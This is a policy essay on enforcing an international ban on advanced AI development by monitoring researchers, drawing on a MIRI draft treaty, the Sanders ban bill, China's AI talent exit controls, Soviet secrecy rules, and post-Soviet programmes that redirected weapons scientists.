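| Registration | US laboratories must register before they keep dangerous germs such as anthrax | People with something to hide may not sign up |
| Licensing | US researchers need approval before they begin a clinical trial | Officials must predict what the research will lead to |
| Monitoring | Government inspectors work full-time at every US nuclear power plant | Inspectors must know where to look |

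Article IX relies mainly on monitoring. It doesn't create a formal register, though an agency would almost certainly need a list of names to track people's jobs. The draft uses licensing elsewhere, requiring American and Chinese inspectors to approve medium-sized training runs.

A register can make an offence easier to prove, though it won't stop someone who intends to break the law. Scher discusses the related idea of having researchers register their plans for controlled research before starting. He expects this mainly to prevent people from doing banned research by accident. Anyone who did banned work without registering it could no longer plausibly blame a misunderstanding.

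International inspectors already interview people. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its inspectors question staff at the sites they visit, and nuclear inspectors looking for undeclared material may question the operators. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates interviews and whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year.

Interviews would also require few inspectors. If each took one inspector a full day, 23 inspectors could interview 5,000 researchers a year, and about 230 could interview 50,000. It is less clear what the inspectors would learn, because a researcher who is breaking the law can lie. Scher suggests adding lie detection, but notes that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening.

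Interviews may work better as a way for honest employees to report violations. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn that a government might punish whistleblowers or block their messages. They suggest that employees visit a building that the foreign inspectors have secured. If every employee visits for the same length of time, the government can't tell who reported a violation.

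### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have recently begun to let outsiders work inside them. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six people from METR had access much like that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. It can't veto their reports, though it can insist on narrow redactions.

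OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements are a useful precedent for auditors, but the companies invited the evaluators, and the evaluators assess risks rather than enforce a ban. Auditors under the MIRI draft would be much harder to accept, because some of the auditors at American companies would come from China. In June 2026 the US government would not even let Anthropic's own foreign staff use Fable 5.

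Scher suggests that an AI system could review a company's code and reveal only whether it found banned work. That would protect trade secrets, but both governments would have to trust the system, and inspectors would need to know that the company had submitted all its code.

### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would require of individuals

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would mainly prohibit certain work, by individuals as well as companies. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, they propose up to 20 years in prison for a person who breaks the ban, which they compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Their summary includes no duty to register, attend interviews or report a change of job.

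Reason's critical article *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" traits, one of which is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Both reckless and deliberate violations would be crimes. The sponsors have said that today's models can already automate research, so Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw existing frontier AI. If that is right, engineers at frontier companies could risk prison by continuing to do their jobs. Someone who kept a copy of a sufficiently capable open-weight model might also be breaking the law.

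The bill's licensing rules apply to companies. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that work on systems trained with 10^25 FLOP or more would stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. A small team that trained a brain-like AI with 2 × 10^22 FLOP would be far below that threshold. The team would still break the law if its AI was superintelligent or had a precursor trait, but the sponsors' summary doesn't describe a way to find such a team.

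The bill has not become law and is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Some employees of leading AI companies support it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. Their support suggests that some researchers would report a secret project, but this evidence is weak because the project's leaders would try not to hire people like them.

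### The chance of exposing a secret project

Suppose each member of a secret project has a chance *p* of exposing it, whether by reporting it, boasting about it or making a mistake. If the members' chances are independent and there are *n* members, the chance that at least one of them exposes the project is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Nobody seems to have measured *p* for AI research, so these figures are only illustrations:

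| Chance that each member exposes the project | 3 members | 10 members | 50 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 39% |
| 10% | 27% | 65% | 99.5% |
| 30% | 66% | 97% | Almost 100% |
| 0% in half of all projects, 20% in the rest | 24% | 45% | 50% |

If each member has a 10% chance of exposing a secret project, one with 50 members would almost certainly come to light, while one with three would probably stay secret. Scher and colleagues also think a determined intelligence service would probably notice a large project but could miss a small one.

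The table's last row drops the assumption of independence. The average chance per member is still 10%, but half of the projects contain nobody who would talk, so those stay secret no matter how many people they hire. Real projects may well be like this, because their leaders can choose people who believe in the work, divide it so that few members understand its purpose, and threaten everyone with the same punishment.

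The Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff after signing the 1972 treaty that banned it. Western governments were suspicious, but they had no detailed account from a senior insider until the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989. If each staff member really had an independent 10% chance of exposing the programme, it could hardly have stayed secret for so long.

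Shorter projects are also less likely to be exposed. If each person has a 10% chance per year of exposing the project, a team of three has a 47% chance of being exposed over two years and an 8% chance over three months.

Cheap training makes detection harder because people can work in small teams and many teams can try at once. If each person has a 10% chance of exposing their project, a single project of 60 people has a 99.8% chance of exposure. If those people instead formed 20 teams of three, about 15 teams would stay secret. Friends who start a project together are probably also less likely to betray it than employees of a large one. If AI agents let ten people do the work of 50, the chance of exposure falls from 99.5% to 65%.

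Governments could offer rewards to make people more willing to expose projects. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. If rewards raised each person's chance of exposing a project from 10% to 30%, the chance that a three-person team would be exposed would rise from 27% to 66%. But Scher and colleagues warn that such rewards may look like paying citizens to betray their countries.

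Police could also pose as recruiters or chip sellers to catch people who want to join or supply a secret project. This might work against a small team still looking for members or equipment, but would be of little use against three friends who already own ten H100s.

Researchers are more optimistic about checking data centres. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Such checks would help enforce limits on chips, but they would not find a team that never used a data centre.

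### Unclear rules, stolen lists and researchers who move

A researcher often can't know in advance whether a project falls under Article VIII. The article restricts methods that would "significantly" increase a general system's abilities or "dramatically" reduce the compute it needs, and either effect can be hard to predict.

Scientists in other fields have agreed on limits that were easier to recognise. In 1975, biologists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed to voluntary guidelines that ruled out certain experiments, such as cloning DNA containing toxin genes. A biologist could tell before starting whether an experiment involved a toxin gene.

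Under the MIRI draft, AI researchers could ask the Research Controls division for a ruling, and the division could change its definitions as the field developed. This would help people who want to obey the law. But rules that keep changing are a poor basis for prison sentences, and others could learn from a published ruling which ideas look promising. Article IX also doesn't guarantee immunity to people who report an accidental discovery, and without it, many would probably keep quiet.

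A register could also show spies and recruiters who has rare skills and where they work. Interview records would be even more useful to them. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people. The MIRI draft would require the treaty's technical body to give the United States and China everything it received, including any registers, so neither country would need to steal the files.

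The extra harm would be small for well-known researchers, whose jobs and papers are already public, but larger for people whose employers keep their names secret. A national agency could reduce the risk by keeping its full list within the country and giving foreign inspectors only the names they need for interviews.

Barnett warns that tracking would also fail if researchers moved to countries that refused to cooperate. Many leading researchers already work outside the United States and China, so experts who wanted to leave would have places to go. Governments might also refuse to let inspectors see their classified research. Other countries would then have trouble confirming that there was no secret AI programme, even if there was none.

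A register might at least give some warning. If several leading researchers left their jobs and moved to the same country, officials would have a reason to investigate. The draft would then allow sanctions, visa bans and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved. Such attacks might stop work at a large data centre but would do little against three researchers with ten chips in a rented office. A government that feared this might prefer to stop its experts from leaving.

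## Keeping experts from leaving: Soviet secrecy rules and China's exit controls

An exit control bars certain people from leaving the country without official permission. The Soviet Union applied such controls to its weapons scientists for decades, within a larger system that also controlled where they lived, what they published and which foreigners they met. China has recently begun to require some of its leading AI researchers and executives to get permission before they leave the country.

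### How the Soviet Union held its scientists

Many Soviet nuclear weapons designers lived in closed cities, guarded towns that did not appear on maps. One of the most important was Arzamas-16, about 250 miles from Moscow, where scientists developed the first Soviet atomic and hydrogen bombs. The towns' names combined a nearby city with a post office box number, according to the Nuclear Museum. *Atomized urbanism* (Siddiqi, 2021) argues that the closed cities copied their isolation and evasive language from the Gulag, the Soviet prison camp system.

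At first, officials took away specialists' passports and let them leave only in exceptional circumstances, such as a close relative's death or an urgent medical problem, according to Gateway to Russia's *5 facts about closed towns in the USSR & Russia*. Travellers had to submit their route and a pledge of secrecy, and they used a cover story after passing the checkpoint.

Scientists in ordinary cities also worked under supervision. *The materiality of secrets* (Siddiqi, 2023) describes instructions from March 1948 that required every Soviet enterprise to have a security office, later called the first department. The office answered to the enterprise's director but was also in direct contact with the state security ministry, later the KGB. Employees filled in a detailed questionnaire about their background and signed an oath to protect state secrets. In military institutes, the head of the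 first department was usually a deputy director and helped run the institute.

A separate agency, Glavlit, censored publications using a list of forbidden topics. By 1987 the list was 183 pages long. The list was secret, so people who had never seen it often withheld more than the law required.

In 1969, Soviet engineers returned from a machine-tool exhibition in Paris and wrote a 350-page report on what they had seen. They didn't know that a new order had made every report on a foreign trip secret. Their first department told them to copy the whole report out by hand so that typists in the secret section could retype it. After the head of the enterprise pressed them, security staff agreed to stamp the back of every page instead.

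Siddiqi argues that this system mainly controlled objects and rooms. In 1954 a rocket institute kept searching for a lost report for months after a commission found that the report contained no real secrets. In the 1980s first departments sealed photocopiers over national holidays but for a time ignored desktop computers because computers didn't use paper. Similar habits would do little to protect an AI training method, which a researcher can remember or send as a small file.

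### Years of waiting for an exit visa

Soviet citizens needed permission to emigrate, and the state often refused it to people who had worked near secrets. Those it refused became known as refuseniks. In *Soviets Urged to Shorten Life of State Secrets*, Carr describes the case of Victor Brailovsky, a cyberneticist, and his wife Irma, a computer scientist, who applied in 1972. Four years later officials let Victor go but refused Irma, because she could have managed to "listen and hear something secret" at work. The couple reached Israel about fifteen years after applying.

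Keeping these scientists at home denied their skills to other countries, but the Soviet state also lost much of their work. Benjamin Levich, a member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, applied to emigrate in 1972 and lost his university chair, his institute post and his places on five scientific committees, according to JTA's *Levich Denied Visa*. Chemistry World's *Scientists who applied to emigrate from the Soviet Union* reports that institutes could bar refuseniks from laboratories, computers and specialist libraries. Yuri Magarshack, a theoretical physicist who had run a laboratory in Leningrad, spent 11 years as a refusenik and supported himself as a lifeguard, Spector writes in *Refuseniks Celebrate New Triumphs, Face New Hurdles*.

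Officials could also use secrecy as an excuse. The Chronicle of Current Events' *Right to Leave, September 1977-November 1978 (51.16)* (2021) reproduces a protest by the dissident Viktor Nekipelov after officials refused him a visa on security grounds. He said that he had never had access to state secrets and that the real reason was his political views.

Even this system failed to stop some trusted people from leaving. Vladimir Pasechnik, the bioweapons scientist who exposed the Soviet programme in 1989, defected during an official trip to Paris.

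### Privileges, and what happened when the money stopped

The closed cities offered a good life by Soviet standards, with higher pay, better housing and well-stocked shops. After the first atomic test in 1949, the government gave leading designers medals, cars, country houses and free education for their children. Many scientists were also proud of the work, so it is hard to say how many would have left if they had been allowed to.

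The privileges disappeared quickly after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Prices soared and wages arrived months late. In 1992, Russian officers at a Moscow airport stopped dozens of missile specialists and their relatives who were about to fly to North Korea. Four years later, Vladimir Nechai, the director of the nuclear weapons laboratory at Chelyabinsk-70, killed himself after struggling to pay his staff. By then, foreign governments had begun paying weapons scientists to do civilian work.

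The trouble went well beyond weapons laboratories. The National Academies' *Swords into Market Shares* (2000) counts 65 Russian science cities with three million people, many of them in towns that were never closed. It also quotes a 1999 newspaper warning that the science cities could become ghost towns. The physical barriers lasted much longer than the privileges. Russia still had 38 closed cities in 2019, according to Siddiqi.

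The airport case shows that exit controls could still catch a large group after the money had run out. But by then specialists had a strong reason to leave, and they could also answer a foreign client's questions without travelling.

### China's restrictions in 2025 and 2026

Some of China's restrictions are in published law, but others are known only from press reports based on unnamed sources.

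| Date | Restriction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Officials advise AI leaders not to visit the United States | Press report, unnamed sources |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek staff hand over their passports | Press reports |
| May 2026 | Leading AI staff at private companies need approval to travel abroad | Press report, unnamed sources |
| 1 July 2026 | Limits on sending technical staff abroad | Published law |
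| 15 September 2026 | Officials may stop people who break technology-export rules from leaving | Published law |
| Late September 2026 | Some executives' spouses and children need approval too | Press report, unnamed sources |

The Wall Street Journal reported the advice against American travel. According to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, officials feared that travellers would leak technical information, that American companies would buy valuable technology, or that the United States would detain executives as bargaining chips. China had some reason for the last fear, because in 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese company Huawei, at America's request.

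DeepSeek's staff began handing over their passports soon after the company released its R1 model, on the grounds that they might know state or commercial secrets. The Next Web, drawing on a Bloomberg report, says other AI companies were also asking researchers for their passports by May 2026. This wider claim is less certain, because *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) summarises the same report but mentions passport holds only as an older practice affecting academics, public employees and executives of state companies.

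In March 2026, Chinese officials reportedly barred the chief executive of Manus from leaving the country. Manus is an AI company that began in China and moved to Singapore, and Meta had agreed to buy it for $2 billion. In April, the Chinese government ordered Meta to undo the purchase. The case was a warning to founders who hoped to move a company out of China and sell it to an American buyer.

On 26 May, Bloomberg reported that Chinese government agencies had begun restricting overseas travel by people in advanced AI work whom they considered strategically important, including some at Alibaba and DeepSeek. These people needed approval before any trip abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to its article *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba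 and DeepSeek* (2026). It is unclear whether officials choose people by seniority, role or something else.

China's new exit controls extended to employees of private companies. The country had long limited travel by university researchers, nuclear scientists and the staff of state-owned companies, as 정 (2026) notes in *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한*. But many of its best AI specialists became known after ChatGPT appeared, while working at large technology companies or start-ups that the older rules did not cover.

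### What the published laws allow

The first of the two laws concerns investment abroad. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued it on 1 June, and it took effect a month later, according to Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026). The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* quotes the law's provision on staff, which restricts sending technical personnel abroad, organising people to work in other countries, giving technical guidance across borders and arranging training abroad in connection with prohibited exports. A company therefore can't get around a ban on exporting a technology by sending the engineers who understand it. The American deemed-export rule has a similar purpose but applies to foreigners inside the United States.

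The second law, translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), covers exit and entry in general. Article 4 lets government departments stop citizens from leaving if those citizens have broken rules, such as those on technology exports, in a way that "may endanger national industrial security or technological security." These bans have no fixed term, unlike those for some other offences, which last between six months and three years.

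Lawyers disagree about how broadly Article 4 applies. Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, conclude that officials may not bar someone from leaving only because of their job or employer, and that the law creates no general exit-approval system. CISTEC's *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), an analysis by a Japanese export-control organisation, reads the article as a clear legal basis for exit bans wherever national security may be at risk, even without a breach of export rules. The article's wording fits the narrower reading better, since it requires a violation.

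If the narrower reading is right, the new law does not explain the travel approvals that Bloomberg reported in May, which apply to people nobody has accused of anything. Officials may be relying on a law in force since 2013 that lets them keep anyone who might endanger national security from leaving the country. They may also be working through employers. Song and Guan distinguish an organisation's own rules on travel and passports from a formal ban that border officers enforce, though the difference matters little to a researcher whose employer holds their passport.

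Officials must normally give a banned person written reasons and explain how to appeal. They may skip this if notice could affect national security, so an AI researcher might not learn of a ban until reaching the airport. The government's internet regulator has tried to reassure ordinary travellers that they are not the target, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). In AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, says the activities covered "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted."

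### The extension to families

On 28 September, Bloomberg reported that close relatives of some AI and chip executives now needed permission even for short trips. 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, adds that this was not a complete travel ban, and that it was unclear whether the rule covered the families of everyone on the list. According to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), two of Bloomberg's sources said agencies had already informed several people, and the government plans to add more names over time.

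Practice appears to vary. In a separate interview for *中國收緊AI人才出境管控 涉密人員家屬出境須審批* (2026), an executive at a well-known Chinese AI-chip company told Sing Tao Daily that he and colleagues with access to secrets had faced exit restrictions for several years and needed strict approval even to visit Hong Kong. He said his wife and children could still travel, and his children could apply to study abroad.

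Restricting families' travel probably makes it safer for the government to let experts travel. A researcher at a conference in Vancouver is more likely to come home if a spouse and children are still in Hangzhou. Soviet officials often kept a traveller's family behind for the same reason.

### What an exit ban can protect

China's government has good reason to worry about losing engineers, because those who move to American companies may take tacit skills with them. Asia Times (2026) describes the September rules as an attempt to stop experienced engineers from leaking such know-how. An exit ban also makes it harder for a foreign company to acquire a whole team, as Meta tried to do with Manus.

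But the ban doesn't stop researchers from sharing their results. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, about five weeks after the report on families, so anyone abroad could download the model. Moonshot can still keep its training data and failed experiments secret, so travel limits may protect part of its advantage. The Soviet Union also restricted publications and foreign contact. To match that secrecy, the Chinese government would have to end the open releases that have made its companies' models popular abroad.

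Specific secrets also lose value quickly in AI. If training efficiency triples every year, a method five years out of date needs 3^5, or 243, times as much compute as the latest one. If officials barred a researcher from secret work and from leaving the country for five years, the researcher would have little of value left to leak. General skill lasts much longer, as the United States learned from Qian Xuesen, so a government worried about skill has a reason to extend the exit ban indefinitely. Scientists at the meeting that Carr reported were already debating how long a state may hold someone who knows a secret. Russia's 1996 law on leaving the country set a normal limit of five years after a person's last access to secrets, and a maximum of ten.

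None of this prevents anyone from building general AI. China's restrictions are meant to keep an advantage over the United States, and researchers who can't leave can still develop more capable systems in Beijing or Hangzhou. American companies may progress a little more slowly without them, but Chinese companies may progress faster, so the restrictions could either delay or hasten the first dangerous system.

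Exit control could help a treaty like MIRI's by keeping experts from moving to countries outside the agreement. But a researcher could send a method abroad as a program, and if ten H100s were enough to run it, no expert would have to travel. The treaty countries would also have to trust each other to stop the work at home. Exit control would help a government that wanted to cheat by keeping potential whistleblowers from leaving.

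### Fewer departures, but also fewer returns

The main objection from China's own point of view is that exit bans may discourage people from coming back. Bloomberg suggests that ambitious specialists may have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers, before they are important enough to be listed. heise online's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent* also warns that the restrictions could backfire.

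The effect of an exit ban depends on how many experts would otherwise leave and how many would return. Suppose that without a ban, *L* experts would leave each year and *R* would return. If the ban stops a share *s* of those leaving and deters a share *d* of those returning, it increases the number of experts in the country only if *sL* is greater than *dR*, leaving aside those who emigrate early to avoid it. For example, if 30 would leave and the ban stops 90% of them, the country keeps 27 people. If 100 would have returned, deterring 27% of them cancels that gain. These numbers are invented, but they show why a country that attracts more experts than it loses is most at risk from its own exit ban.

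China has gained a lot from people who returned and were free to leave again, including the DeepSeek researchers who had worked or studied in the United States. Song-Chun Zhu left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 for a generously funded AI institute in Beijing. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs article, the Oxford researcher Alexander Yen warns that returning can now mean losing the freedom to leave. He recalls the weapons scientists Yao Tongbin and Deng Jiaxian, who came back after 1949 and were persecuted during the Cultural Revolution.

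There is little evidence yet on how many people the restrictions have deterred. The steep fall that Stanford found in AI researchers moving to the United States covers people from every country, and American visa policy or better jobs elsewhere could explain much of it. Sheehan and Zhuang's study ended in 2025, before the broader restrictions. There seem to be no published figures on returns to China since May 2026. If few researchers were trying to leave China, the bans prevent few departures and could still discourage people abroad from moving there.

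China's exit controls are also likely to reduce collaboration. A researcher who needs permission for each trip may miss conferences, visits to other laboratories and joint projects, where foreign scientists also learn what Chinese laboratories are doing. The Next Web predicts that the rules will become harder to enforce as they spread from a few DeepSeek employees to several thousand researchers.

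Democracies would have trouble copying these controls. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States has ratified and China has only signed, protects the right to leave any country. It allows exceptions for national security, but in 1999 the UN committee that interprets it concluded that merely knowing state secrets does not justify a ban. Yen proposes milder conditions for people trained with public money, such as cooling-off periods, repayment clauses and a duty to report later jobs, but he puts more weight on research funding and good colleagues. Damien Ma, the director of the research centre Carnegie China, takes a similar view of China's policy. He told the newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent.

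## Paying weapons scientists to do other work

A redirection programme offers experts paid civilian work so that they don't sell or use dangerous skills. The largest ones began after the Soviet Union collapsed, when Western governments feared that its weapons scientists would go to work for Iran, Iraq or North Korea.

The worry was reasonable. State funding for Russian science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a 2004 lecture. Staff at the nuclear laboratory Chelyabinsk-70, whose director killed himself in 1996, had gone unpaid for more than five months, according to a memo from PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region.

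### How the International Science and Technology Center worked

In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. It made its first grants in 1994. According to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a review by Congress's audit office, the Center mainly targeted senior scientists who had developed nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles to carry them. Officials at the Center and its Ukrainian counterpart estimated that there were 30,000 to 75,000 such scientists when the Soviet Union fell.

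The scientists stayed at their institutes and applied in teams, along with junior colleagues and technicians. Each team proposed civilian research, such as work on a cancer drug or a way to clean up pollution. Its government had to approve the proposal and certify that the senior members had weapons expertise. The Center then passed the proposal to the donors, who each decided what to fund.

American reviewers asked whether the research was worth doing, whether senior weapons scientists made up at least half the team, and whether the results could help a weapons programme. They rejected a proposal for a rocket that could launch several satellites at once, because the same technology could launch several warheads. Before a March 2001 meeting, the State Department reviewed 148 proposals for the Moscow centre, found 92 acceptable and funded 31.

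The Center paid scientists directly into their personal bank accounts, which made it harder for institutes to keep the money. Senior scientists received $20–22 a day, tax-free, when the average Russian wage was about $4 a day. A senior scientist who worked the maximum of 220 days could earn up to about $4,800 a year. Institutes received at most 10% of a project's cost for overheads such as heating and electricity.

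By December 2007 the Center had funded 2,578 projects, with 69,218 participants, for a total of $785.2 million, according to Gerber and Ball (2008), in *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*. By about 2010 the total had passed $850 million and about 76,000 scientists had taken part, according to WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates*. The later figures work out to roughly $11,000 per person over the whole period, including equipment and travel.

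### What auditors could and couldn't see

Staff from the Center visited each project at least once. They interviewed scientists in confidence, compared timesheets with financial reports and looked at the results of the research. The Pentagon's auditors carried out another 84 audits in 1999 and 2000 and found mostly small problems. Officials at the Ukrainian centre said that in their most serious case, a scientist charged for time he spent in hospital and then paid the money back.

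But auditors had to give an institute 20 to 35 days' notice of a visit, and they could examine only the work that the grant paid for. For most senior scientists, that was a small part of the year:

| Days worked on US-funded projects in 2000 | Senior scientists | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 3,156 | 48% |
| 51–100 | 1,773 | 27% |
| 101–150 | 961 | 15% |
| 151–200 | 447 | 7% |
| Over 200 | 207 | 3% |

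Based on the midpoint of each range, the average was about 70 days, less than a third of a working year. The scientists could spend the rest of their time on their institute's other work. In Russia that included nuclear weapons research, which the project agreements did not forbid.

The Center is a weak precedent for MIRI's plan to monitor where AI researchers work, because it had no formal way to learn what its scientists did on the other 150 days or after a project ended.

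It is also unclear how many of the right people the Center and its Ukrainian counterpart reached. By 2001, all donors together had paid about 21,000 senior weapons scientists, or between 28% and 70% of the total, depending on which estimate of the total is right. The State Department thought it was about half. Four biological weapons institutes under Russia's defence ministry had never submitted a proposal, so the programme had no access to their staff, who may have been among the most dangerous.

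### The Ukrainian centre and the Energy Department's programme

The United States, Canada, Sweden and Ukraine agreed in 1993 to create a similar centre in Kiev, which began making grants in 1995. By December 1999 it had approved over 240 projects worth $32.1 million and involving more than 5,000 scientists and engineers, according to *Efforts to Strengthen Export Controls and Combat Illicit Trafficking and Brain Drain* (Parrish and Robinson, 2000).

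The US Department of Energy started its own programme, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, in 1994. It paid scientists for civilian research and tried to create lasting jobs for them in private companies. Each project eventually needed an American company to share the cost.

A 1999 audit found that one of the department's programmes had spent 63% of its funding in the United States, according to Internet Scout's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*. Congress then let the department's own laboratories spend no more than 35% of the funding on oversight, and barred the programme from paying scientists who had never worked on weapons of mass destruction.

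### A survey of 602 Russian scientists

Nobody knows how many scientists would have sold their skills without grants. For *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), Ball and Gerber instead asked Russian scientists about their intentions. Deborah Yarsike Ball was an analyst at Lawrence Livermore, the American weapons laboratory, and Theodore Gerber is a sociologist. Between November 2002 and January 2003, interviewers spoke to 602 physicists, chemists and biologists, who each received $10. Only 52 of those contacted refused.

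About a fifth of the scientists said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. The share was 12% among those who had received a Western grant and 25% among the rest, according to the Wilson Center summary. Older scientists, women and people living in or near Moscow were less willing to go.

The summary gives an overall figure of 21%. Half of the respondents had received Western grants, so a simple average would be 18.5%. The difference is probably due to weighting. Gerber and Ball interviewed extra people who had received or applied for the Center's grants, then gave their answers less weight so that the results would represent the wider group. The 21% figure fits if about 31% of that wider group had received a Western grant.

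Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 12% and 25% in a sample of this size, but the grants may not have caused all of it. Scientists who apply for Western money are probably more comfortable working openly with foreigners, and reviewers then choose the best applicants. Such people may never have been very interested in moving to North Korea. The comparison group also included scientists whose applications had failed, some of whom may have felt bitter towards the West.

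In a conference paper, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, Ball and Gerber report that Russian grants did not reduce scientists' willingness to go. This counts somewhat against the idea that people who win grants are simply better scientists with more to lose at home. But Russian grants tended to be small, so they may have offered too little money to matter.

The State Department paid for the survey to evaluate the Center, and interviewers told respondents they were assessing Western aid. Scientists with grants therefore had a reason to give answers that would protect their funding. Ball's employer also took part in the Energy Department's programme. Gerber and Ball say State Department officials never pressed them to shape the results.

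A bigger weakness is that the survey covered only open institutes, which did both civilian and military research. Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy refused access to its institutes, where many of the most worrying experts worked. In 2004 Ball and Gerber got 600 interviews at 11 closed biological institutes, but only by letting the institutes' own employees ask the questions, and few people would tell a colleague that they might defect. But in the open institutes, scientists who had done weapons research were no more or less willing to go than the others, so the omission of the closed institutes is a little less worrying.

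If the grants caused the whole difference of 13 percentage points, then paying 100 scientists changed the minds of about 13. At roughly $11,000 per scientist, each changed mind cost about $85,000. This would be a bargain if even a few of them would otherwise have helped to build a bomb. But the survey measured what people said they would consider, and most people who would consider a job abroad never take one.

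### Where the scientists went

Records of actual emigration are more reassuring. *International scientific migrations* reports that more than 96% of the people who emigrated from Russia's science sector in 1992 and 1993 went to Germany, Israel or the United States. For each researcher who emigrated, around ten left science for other work inside Russia. According to the National Academies book *Swords into Market Shares*, few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets by 2000, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen.

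These figures would miss someone who left in secret or sold a design by post. Even so, most of the weapons scientists the programmes never reached seem not to have sold anything either, so the grants explain only part of this restraint. Family, patriotism, exit controls and reluctance to live in North Korea must have stopped many people as well.

### The 2007 audit of the Energy Department's programme

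By 2007 the Energy Department said its programme had paid more than 16,770 people and created 2,790 lasting private jobs. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) concluded that the department had overstated both achievements. The auditors examined 207 projects and found complete payment records for 97, which had 6,453 participants. The department disputed much of what they found.

| Subject | Auditors' finding | Energy Department's reply |
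|---|---|---|
| Weapons experience | 54% of the participants claimed none | Records for all projects show that most participants had it |
| Young staff | 972 were born in 1970 or later, too late to have worked on Soviet weapons | Some projects need younger staff to succeed and so attract the older experts |
| Private jobs | Nearly a third were part-time, and many could not be confirmed | Any civilian job helps, whether full-time or part-time |
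| Future of the programme | The department should reassess whether anyone still needs it | An internal review had already justified it |

The auditors did not choose the projects at random, so the 54% figure may not hold for the whole programme. But the 97 projects included more than a third of all the people the department claimed to have reached. GAO also doubted that the department could have analysed the records of every project in the time it took to reply.

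The figure depends on what participants said about themselves. Some may have hidden their past, and officials told the auditors that scientists on one project had instructions not to discuss weapons work. Others had a reason to exaggerate, because the programme was supposed to pay people with weapons experience. Participants who claimed such experience received about $5,000 on average and the rest about $2,900, so the programme targeted its money somewhat better than the share of participants claiming experience suggests.

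The department's checks were poor. It funded a $1 million search for useful natural compounds based on a proposal naming 27 people. The project eventually paid 152, and the auditors found no record that anyone had checked the others. In another case, an American official was confident that a $250,000 project employed Soviet biological weapons scientists. The project's Russian leader told the auditors that neither he nor his institute had ever worked on biological weapons, and the department cancelled the project.

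American officials could do little to check such claims independently. The Russian government refused to provide scientists' CVs, and some laboratory staff said Russian law forbade them from asking about people's backgrounds. Backgrounds would be easier to check in an AI programme, because most leading researchers have published papers, but the same problem would arise with anyone whose work had always been secret.

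### Did the grants keep weapons laboratories going?

Government Executive's *GAO lashes U.S. effort to employ Russian weapons scientists* (2008) quotes the charge that the programme "perversely funded a younger generation" of Russian weapons scientists. The charge has some support, since officials at 10 of the 22 Russian and Ukrainian institutes in the audit said the money helped them recruit and keep young staff. The Jamestown Foundation reports a similar concern from the 1999 audit, that American money may have gone to scientists who were still developing weapons for Russia or to institutes that had helped other countries.

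A programme meant to stop weapons scientists from selling dangerous skills can also make those skills last longer, because keeping a laboratory's staff together preserves their tacit knowledge. A weapons designer who becomes a trader slowly gets out of practice and has no young colleagues to teach. With a grant, the designer can stay at the institute, use much the same skills and pass them on.

The State Department's reviewers knew about this problem and considered whether a grant would keep open an institute that might otherwise have shrunk. The trade-off was easier to accept in the 1990s because Russia already had thousands of nuclear weapons. Preserving some of its expertise added little danger, while a few of its designers could have greatly helped a country without nuclear weapons.

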